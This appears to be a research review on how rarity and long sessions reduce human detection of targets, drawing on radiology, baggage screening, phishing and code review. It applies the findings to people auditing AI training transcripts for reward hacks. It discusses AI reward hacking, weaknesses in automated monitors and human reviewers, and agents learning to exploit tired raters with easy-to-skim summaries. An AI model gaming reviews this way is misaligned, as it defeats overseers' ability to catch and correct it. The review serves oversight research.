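Here s is the spread of evidence from clean items divided by the spread of evidence from targets. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) notes that recent prevalence experiments favour d_a with s set to 0.6 over d′ for such tasks. An s of 0.6 means that evidence from targets is about 1.7 times as spread out as evidence from clean items.

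With s at 0.6, a more cautious searcher whose z(F) falls by 1 should see z(H) fall by only 0.6. Since d′ is z(H) − z(F), it would rise by 0.4 even though the person's ability hadn't changed at all. Caution should therefore push d′ up when targets are rare, as in Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking data, where d′ was higher at 10% prevalence than at 50%. If d′ merely stays level, something else must be pulling it down. For Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, d′ was the same at 50% and 2% prevalence, but d_a falls from about 3.3 to 3.0. (Both figures are rough, because they depend on a handful of false alarms.)

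*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking experiments in which people searched less thoroughly when targets were rare. Less thorough search would probably reduce discriminability modestly, so the constant d′ in the pooled results is weak evidence that rarity affects only people's willingness to flag.

### Mammographers, screeners and inspectors

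Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far the criterion shifted, even though professionals have more training than students and more reason to care about a miss. Laboratory experiments can't fully settle whether professionals resist the effect at work, however, because professionals in an experiment know that no patient or passenger depends on their answers.

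Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with confirmed cancers and 50 without, gave them fictitious patient details and added them to an urban hospital's screening queue over nine months. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported spotting an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, with prevalence at 50%.

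The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, not counting any case that the same person had already read in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

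Of these studies, this one is the most like an audit, because trained people worked through a real queue in which almost everything was clean, and the investigators knew which items contained targets. But the clinical phase included only 50 cancers, so a 30% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in stakes as well as prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. That is a good answer to the worry that they were careless in the clinic, but stakes affect the criterion as well as effort. Flagging a healthy woman's mammogram in the clinic means she has to come back for more tests, whereas in the laboratory it has no consequences for her. A radiologist who wanted to avoid needless tests could flag less readily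 in the clinic even if cancers were equally common in both places. The bias could also run in the other direction, because radiologists may carry their clinical caution into a three-hour laboratory session. The comparison would then understate how much rarity matters.

Evans and colleagues couldn't remove these differences. Radiologists would have noticed at once if the prevalence in the clinic had risen to 50%, or even 10%, and testing them at 1% prevalence in the laboratory would have required them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

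Calculated from the error rates, the radiologists' d′ fell from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic, and their criterion c rose from −0.28 to 0.16. With so few cases, the difference in d′ may be noise, but it is compatible with a less thorough search in the clinic. When prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, an ideal observer with fixed stakes should raise c by ln(99)/d′, which is between 2.6 and 3.4 for these values of d′, but the radiologists raised it by only 0.44.

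If the radiologists had fully followed the ideal rule, they would have missed nearly every cancer in the clinic. The rule is therefore a useful benchmark for whether caution is justified, but it would poorly predict what experts do. With equal stakes, reviewers who adjust as little as these radiologists did would catch more rare hacks than the ideal observer, but would also raise more false alarms.

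#### Why an earlier experiment with radiologists found nothing

In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff cited this as a sign that the low-prevalence effect might not extend to slow, careful reading. The findings of Gur and colleagues and Evans and colleagues appear to conflict mostly because the two studies measured accuracy differently.

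Gur and colleagues measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It stays the same wherever the reader puts the cutoff for flagging. In the equal-spread model, a reader with a d′ of 3 would have an AUC of 98% whether they caught 93% of targets at 50% prevalence or 49% at 1% prevalence.

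A pure criterion shift would therefore leave AUC unchanged. Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008 and found, according to Evans and colleagues, that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift. Anyone who evaluates hack reviewers by AUC alone could similarly overlook a large rise in misses.

The null result is still some evidence that rarity did not make radiologists search much less thoroughly. If it had, their ranking of cases should have suffered too, and Gur and colleagues saw no significant sign of that. Careful readers of medical images may be less likely to quit early than volunteers who search hundreds of displays for course credit. However, Evans and colleagues also cite an effect of prevalence on professionals who screen for cervical cancer, which suggests that the effect is real among experts.

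#### Checkpoints and production lines

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners in 2013. The screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in the first three sets and the fifth, and common in the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over into the fifth.

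The experiment confirms that training as a screener doesn't remove the effect of rarity, but it can't isolate the cause of the improvement as well as a laboratory experiment with a balanced order. By the fourth set, the screeners had already practiced on three. According to Caruso and colleagues, the set with many threats was also the only one with feedback on each trial. Practice or feedback could have contributed to both the improvement and its persistence. Because the improvement persisted, researchers have tried, as a remedy, short periods in which targets are common.

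Researchers on industrial inspection studied the same problem decades earlier. Harris (1968) and Fox and Haslegrave (1969) varied the proportion of items that were defective and reported that people found a smaller share of the defects when defects were rarer. These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to computer displays or X-ray images.

Rarity affects detection similarly across these very different kinds of work, which is the best reason to expect a similar effect in transcript review. The specific miss rates transfer less well. They were around 30% for rare targets in Wolfe's 2005 experiment, in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment and in the mammography clinic, but this is partly a coincidence, because the targets differed in difficulty and the searchers differed in speed, stakes and feedback. At the same prevalence, the miss rate could be quite different for hacks that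 are easier or harder to spot.

### Targets well below 1%

Caruso and colleagues set a minimum of 1% for the low-prevalence condition, and most of the experiments they pooled used between 2% and 5%. These rates are largely a practical choice, because volunteers would have to search thousands of displays to see a handful of rarer targets. Many hacks worth finding in an audit are rarer than any target in the pooled data.

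Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated bags for 78 kinds of prohibited item, some of which hardly ever appear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players detected 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds of item appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players detected only 27% of those.

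Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.92, meaning that frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency costs the same number of percentage points. A fall from 1% to 0.1% would hurt detection as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. (The curve can't continue forever, because it would eventually predict a hit rate below zero.)

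Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the gap between the two prevalence levels, by 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. If this trend holds at lower prevalence, going from 1% to 0.1% would shift the criterion by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and observers would miss hardly any more of the targets. Under the ideal rule, by contrast, the same step more than halves the hit rate of an observer with a d′ of 3 and equal stakes.

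The straight line is unreliable in this range. It comes from comparisons in which the gap was between 25 and 48 percentage points, with most of the low-prevalence conditions bunched together. A curve that steepens near zero could fit those data about as well. The game data cover this range and favour a continuing decline, but they also have problems.

The game's designers chose the mix of items that players saw. If they made rare items harder to see, the difference in visibility would look like an effect of frequency. Random differences in visibility would only have scattered the points around the curve, so the close fit suggests that any such bias would have to track frequency fairly closely. Practice is a more plausible alternative explanation, because players had far fewer chances to learn what rare items look like in a cluttered bag and may not have recognised them. Hit rates alone also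 can't show whether players became more cautious about rare items, overlooked them or failed to recognise them.

The role of practice may not matter much for a forecast about audits, because reviewers will also have had little practice with the rarest hacks. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If unfamiliarity causes most of the misses, showing reviewers examples of rare hacks could help even though the hacks remain rare in the queue.

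The game also measures a different kind of rarity from most laboratory experiments. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made all targets rare, so searchers had little reason to expect any. Players of the game hunt for 78 kinds of item, so they can find targets regularly while seldom seeing any one of the rare kinds. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports a suggestion that common items crowd out unusual ones. This resembles the guidance account, in which searchers prioritize what they usually find.

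Medical screening involves both kinds of rarity. Mitroff and Biggs give a cancer rate of about 0.5% in mammography, while one sign of cancer, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Reward hacks could be similar. If 2% of transcripts contained a hack and the hacks were split evenly among 20 types, each type would appear in one transcript in a thousand. A reviewer could then miss most hacks of a new type with little effect on the overall hit rate.

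## Whether detection falls over a long session

Reviewers miss a larger share of reward hacks when the hacks are rare, starting with the first transcript. Detection may fall further over a long session. Researchers first studied this possibility because of radar. During the Second World War, British radar operators started to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and more aircraft after about 45. The wartime report is weak evidence, since Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found few details of its methods and no count of the operators.

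In a laboratory test designed by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand that normally moved one step at a time and reported each occasional jump of two steps. The longest watches lasted two hours. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports that the hand ticked every second and made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, which is fewer than 1% of its movements. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection dropped by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch.

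*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the drop in detection. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

A double jump in Mackworth's clock task was over in a moment, but a reward hack stays in view until the reviewer moves on. Whether reviewers would show the same decline in detection therefore depends on which features of the clock task caused it.

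### Pace, memory and weak signals

Experimenters began applying signal detection theory to long monitoring sessions in the early 1960s, and their first results conflicted. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals over time but discriminated as well as before. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock whose hand occasionally paused, found that discrimination (d′) fell.

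Parasuraman proposed an explanation in 1979. In some tasks, such as detecting a tone inside a burst of noise, everything the observer needs for the judgement is present at once. In others, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. Parasuraman had people do one kind of task or the other for three 15-minute blocks, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but d′ declined only in the group that had to remember the standard and worked at the faster pace. The earlier literature followed the same pattern, although this combination of demands did not always produce a decline.

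See and colleagues tested the rule in 1995 by pooling 138 conditions from 42 studies. They divided the fall in discriminability between the first and last parts of a session by a measure of random variation. The result averaged 0.71, and most conditions showed some decline. Fast tasks with a remembered sensory standard averaged 0.72, as Parasuraman would have predicted. But slow sensory tasks that put no load on memory averaged 0.91, although the rule predicts no loss for them. That figure is rough because it comes from only seven conditions, but it fits the broader conclusion that discriminability can fall in many sorts of task.

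Pace still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. When people compared sensory signals with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged symbols such as digits and had no standard to remember, it rose from near zero to 0.5. In the other two types of task, a faster pace slightly reduced the loss.

A transcript reviewer reads symbols and compares each command with a remembered idea of what honest work would look like. Only eight of the 138 conditions combined symbols with a remembered standard. The loss in those eight averaged just under 0.8 at both fast and slow paces, but participants were judging simple stimuli such as digits, and eight conditions are too few to forecast the loss for someone reading code.

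Performance seems to decline sooner when signals are weak. When Nuechterlein and colleagues asked people to spot a zero in a stream of blurred digits, performance began to fall within five minutes. But it can also decline when signals are strong. Jane Mackworth and Taylor saw d′, a measure of sensitivity, fall in versions of their clock task that ranged from easy (a d′ of 3) to hard (a d′ of 1).

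### Tired, bored or more cautious

The most popular explanation for the decline is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that monitoring is hard work and that people have less capacity for it as the session goes on. This would explain why a fast pace often makes the decline worse and why rest helps. A fair objection is that nobody has measured the resource directly. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory a qualitative and vague model at best.

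According to underload theory, monitoring is instead too dull to hold attention, so people drift into other thoughts and miss what is in front of them. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) reports a link between this drifting and the decline in performance. This doesn't show which comes first, since the task may also wear people out and cause them to daydream. Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined elements of both theories in 2015. In their account, attentional capacity stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where they direct it.

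A third possibility is that people learn how rare the signals are. They start by reporting more signals than there are, and cut back until their reports roughly match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this as a major reason why observers grow more cautious. It also fits a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of discs every two seconds, with an oversized disc in 2% to 36% of the rows. Over the session, d′ held steady while the criterion rose, and the criterion rose more when targets were rarer. If people do learn the rate this way, rarity and time on task may have a larger effect together than either would alone.

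Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory (2020) assumes that people save effort before they run out of it, by working faster and reporting targets less often. Responses should therefore speed up during a session, whereas depleted observers should slow down. People do slow down in the classic clock-like tasks, but they tend to speed up in inspection work. In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) studied 68 people who did two monitoring tasks. Hit rates fell, but people also responded faster and correctly dismissed more of the non-targets, two changes that fatigue alone doesn't predict.

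These theories are hard to tell apart using hit rates, and d′ helps less than one might expect. *Beyond detection rate* explains that when false alarms are already close to zero, they can hardly fall further, so growing caution looks like a loss of discriminability.

Suppose a reviewer has a true d′ of 3 all day, but the criterion rises from 1.5 in the morning to 2 in the afternoon. The hit rate falls from 50% to 31%. If the reviewer reads 300 clean transcripts in each half of the day, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. The formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero, so analysts often substitute half a false alarm. The estimated d′ would then drop from 2.9 to 2.4, although the reviewer's ability had not changed.

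Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task in which people watched for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the experimenters mixed in names of animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and these lures, the criterion rose over time but discriminability didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can create false declines in d′, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature and that dismissing every reported decline would be a mistake.

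### Separating the criterion from lapses

McCarley and Yamani offered a way round the problem in 2021, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people said "yes" at each strength. The plot is an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a closely related model, in which the chance of a "yes" to an item of strength x is

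P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − k)/τ) + λ × g

Here k is the cutoff and τ is the noise in the person's own processing. The function Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given point, so it is the inverse of z. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of items on which the person isn't attending at all, and g is how often they guess "yes" during a lapse.

Each mechanism changes the curve differently. A more cautious person has a higher k, which shifts the curve to the right, so detection falls most for borderline signals and hardly at all for blatant ones. Poorer discriminability means a larger τ and a flatter curve. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who is inattentive will miss even a blatant signal unless they happen to guess "yes".

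Among 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found evidence that people became more cautious, lapsed more often and discriminated less well between the first and last blocks of a session. Later work has confirmed the rise in caution and lapses more consistently than the loss of discriminability. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* applied the same method to data from 553 people on another task, and found robust changes in caution and lapse rate but none in discriminability. The suggested reason is that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to hold a standard in memory, and their memory of it may have become less precise. That would fit Parasuraman's rule. A preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), also attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses.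 So did *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, which found that people changed how they guessed as well.

All of these were sensory tasks. Gyles and colleagues tried a task that depends on understanding symbols. They told 180 people to imagine monitoring a computer network during a 12-minute session. Every 1.5 seconds four three-digit readings appeared, and participants pressed a key if the readings as a group seemed to come from malicious activity. Malicious activity occurred 20% of the time.

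The hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials, and the share of lapses in which people guessed "yes" fell from 70% to 56%. However, their estimates of the average reading became more accurate, which offset part of the harm, and their cutoff did not change. Without that offset, the model's figures still imply only a small drop in the chance of a "yes" to an unmistakable signal, from 98.5% to 96.9%.

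This is somewhat reassuring about judgements of meaning, but 12 minutes is a very short session. Earlier experiments with symbols produced conflicting results, and Gyles and colleagues point out that some of them probably tested eyesight, because the characters were degraded or surrounded by clutter.

### Mammograms late in the session

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four were of people doing their real jobs. One was the wartime radar report. Another mixed simulated aircraft into live air-traffic data for 16 radar operators and found no decline.

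The same research group had already run a trial in English breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) set out the plan in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Two experts read each woman's mammograms. In half the trial, the second expert read the batch in reverse order, so that if both experts grew less alert towards the end, they would be least alert for different women. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres between December 2012 and November 2014. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers detected.

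That result doesn't rule out a decline in longer sessions. The median batch covered only 35 women, which takes about 40 minutes to read at the average pace. At most centres, the second expert could also see the first one's decision.

In the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to follow experts who read several batches in a row. The analysis covers 360 experts and the first expert's decision on each of 1,069,566 women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The researchers counted how many women an expert had assessed since their last break of at least 20 minutes, up to a maximum of 200. Most experts took more than two hours to assess 200 women.

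| Position since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts became faster and recalled fewer women, but the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Most of the recalls they stopped making were false alarms. The pattern was the same whether experts read a batch forwards or backwards, so it wasn't caused by easier cases coming last. It also held within sessions of any given length, which makes it unlikely that fast readers with low recall rates had chosen the long sessions.

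The data behind the finding of no decline in detection exclude a collapse but not a modest loss. For every five additional women, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the number of cancers found, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

The fourth field study, from Norway, did find a loss. It followed 148 radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases after a break, the number of cancers found fell by 5% and false alarms fell by 19%. This may well agree with the result from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, whose estimate implies a fall of about 4% over the same stretch, although they treat the two as partly at odds. The Norwegian analysis left out cancers that the radiologists missed, and nobody checked whether harder cases tended to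 come at a particular point in the session.

In both datasets, people seem to need more evidence to report a target as time passes (a rising criterion) and to stop searching sooner (a falling quitting threshold). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain both datasets with the two-threshold model that Wolfe and Van Wert developed for rare targets. English experts start with a low criterion, recalling several healthy women for every one with cancer, so when they become stricter they mostly stop recalling cases with minimal signs.

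The same shift in criterion would lower the hit rate more for a reviewer who is already cautious. With a d′ of 3, raising the criterion from −0.5 to 0 lowers the hit rate from 98% to 93%, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers it from 50% to 31%. The small loss in mammography is therefore a poor guide to the loss in an audit where the rarity of hacks has already made reviewers reluctant to flag.

Expert mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day, and their recall rate partly recovered after each pause of 20 minutes or more. Learning the prevalence doesn't easily explain this pattern by itself, because these readers see at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and must already know that cancer is rare. A break might therefore restore some of a reviewer's readiness to flag, even if rarity made them cautious.

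### Baggage screeners under time pressure

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. A security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023) that the limit probably comes from vigilance research like Mackworth's rather than from studies of baggage screening. Airports can check the limit against their own records, because their machines add images of threats to the X-rays of some bags and log whether the screener notices.

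Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed such records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. Overall, time made no difference to detection. But when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

Buser and colleagues ran a four-month experiment at an international airport in which 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others worked for about 20. The two groups inspected 436,512 images in total, and their average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the load was high. Regardless of load, screeners also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on.

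This is the reverse of what underload theory predicts, since boredom should do the most harm when there are few bags. It doesn't fit simple depletion well either, because tired screeners shouldn't speed up. Buser and colleagues favour the effort-saving theory.

Two features of the experiment probably make performance in long sessions look better than it normally would. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes, so the data from later minutes come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. Screeners also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The experiment measured load as the number of images a screener inspected per minute, which depends on the screener's own haste as well as the queue. Some of the screeners whose hit rates fell may therefore have been rushing without any outside pressure.

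Differences between screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore catch more threats by focusing on its weakest screeners than by shortening everyone's sessions.

Laboratory studies with baggage images have mostly found similar results. Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners work through four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times were lower after the first hour. In a 60-minute simulated task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no overall fall in performance, with or without a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, though false alarms became rarer after the first 20 minutes.

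### Breaks, long shifts and the tasks most at risk

The case for frequent breaks is strongest in tasks like the clock test. Klein and Feltmate describe an early version in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. The benefit to detection is hard to find with baggage images. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked during an hour of screening, and performance didn't differ between the three schedules. Breaks may be worth having for other reasons. Screeners in the 2020 experiment reported more distress when they worked without them, and those in the airport study said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average.

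Radiology records suggest that errors become more common late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a comparison of the preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of the reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier reports. Across 2,922,377 examinations, Hanna and colleagues also found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and towards the end of shifts. Neither result isolates fatigue, since the cases and the staffing may also change late in a shift. Still, experts who read well for two hours could do worse near the end of a long shift.

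A fast pace has the best support of the features that make a decline likely, because it appears in both the laboratory experiments and the airport records. Short-lived signals probably matter as much. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view, and the mammography data come close to confirming this. In the laboratory, detection also declines more when signals are weak or when people must compare them with a standard held in memory, but nobody has tested either factor separately at work.

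Control over the pace is the most plausible reason that mammographers' performance declines so much less than that of people monitoring a clock, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Mammographers are trained, care about the outcome, choose their own breaks and can look again at anything doubtful. A reviewer who reads transcripts without a deadline has most of the same advantages. A reviewer who must finish a fixed number per hour is more like a baggage screener with a queue, and would be more likely to miss hacks late in the session.

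## Evidence from reading tasks, code review and agent transcripts

Most experiments on rarity and long sessions asked people to look at pictures, dots or clock hands, whereas a reviewer of training outputs reads text and code. There is much less evidence on how rarity affects this kind of work. One small experiment found the low-prevalence effect in email, and research on photo identification suggests that the effect doesn't require a cluttered scene. Studies of people checking AI agents show that reviewers miss many faults even when faults are common, but these studies don't show what happens when faults become rare.

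### Phishing emails and identity checks

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried a cyberattack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and as attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of their frequency. Mitroff and Biggs found a curve of the same shape in their baggage-screening game.

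The experiment was small. Kaspersky, a security company, points out that all 33 participants were students. At a rate of 1%, each person received three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the result for that rate depends on about 33 attack emails. As in the game, practice may also explain some of the difference, since people in the group with the highest attack rate received 60 attacks each.

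Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". A filter that stops most attacks makes the rest rarer, so the person checking what gets through is more likely to miss them. An audit can have the same problem if the developer discards the transcripts that an automated monitor flags and people sample from the rest, because hacks are rarer in that sample. If people read only the flagged transcripts instead, hacks are more common in their queue. METR's best monitors caught about 85% of hacks with a false alarm rate of about 5%. If 0.1% of all transcripts contain a hack, only about one in 6,300 of those left unflagged by such a monitor will contain one.

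Checking photo identification involves very little search, because the checker only has to decide whether two faces match. The rare target is a mismatch, such as someone using another person's ID. *You shall not pass* set the share of mismatches at 20%, 50% or 80%, and its first experiment found that low prevalence shifted the criterion. Rarity can therefore affect the judgement itself, even when there is little to search.

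Findings on feedback in face matching conflict. Caruso and colleagues cite *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (Papesh, Heisick and Warner, 2018) as an example of an effect that depended on feedback, but *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* describes feedback on wrong decisions as having little impact on the detection of rare mismatches. Telling people to deliberate, or letting them reconsider, did not help much either. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, by contrast, a correction key recovered most of the misses. The difference suggests that hasty key presses are not the main problem in face matching. Security staff, bartenders and others who check identities at work are also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect.

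Face matching is still a visual task, and even the lowest prevalence in *You shall not pass* is far above the rates that matter most in an audit. The email experiment is closer to an audit in both task and prevalence, but it offers less evidence, in less detail.

### Programmers who check an agent's work

People can miss a large share of faults in code even when faults are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

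Like a reward hack, code with a silent defect passes an automatic check without doing what it should. But these defects were ordinary bugs, and the participants were trying to finish a task, whereas an auditor's job is to find what went wrong.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate varied greatly between tasks, but average confidence in the final solution barely changed.

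| Task | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
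| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A reviewer's confidence that a transcript is clean may therefore be a poor indicator of whether it is. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect rather than finding it, so the difference overstates the value of a longer search.

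Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 failures occurred. In six, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. So in 34 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In another five, they produced the evidence but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

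The billing task shows how specific a useful check has to be. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have revealed that the code ignored refunds, since the balance should come to zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have missed the problem. Similarly, a reviewer can spend a long time on a transcript without opening the one file that shows the hack.

An audit would count the four recognised but unfixed defects as hits, which raises the hit rate to about 45%. Rarity can't explain the low hit rate, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect and one-third contained a silent one. The results don't include a false alarm rate for the correct solutions, so they can't show whether the participants had a high criterion or poor discriminability. Skill made some difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although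 there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Expectations may have mattered too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They weren't much more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Wolfe and Van Wert's model predicts this kind of improvement, because discovering a miss makes a searcher more thorough. But practice could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate practice from changed expectations because every participant received the feedback.

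A second pattern may also reflect an effect of recent experience. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This would fit a quitting threshold that drops again after a single clean item. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across all task orders, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

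Professionals also rely on automatic checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves time in ordinary work, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit.

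### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people also become worse at oversight the more they do it. The argument starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator practises less and loses track of what the machine is doing, and so is poorly prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

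Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them and repeatedly asks for approval, so people start to approve without paying close attention. If developers then use those approvals in training, agents may learn to exploit the human rater by producing whatever a tired person approves, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

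The paper contains no new experiment. It relies on older research on automation, developers' accounts of their boredom and fatigue, interviews such as those by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and early studies of people who use AI. One of the AI studies reports lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with help from a language model.

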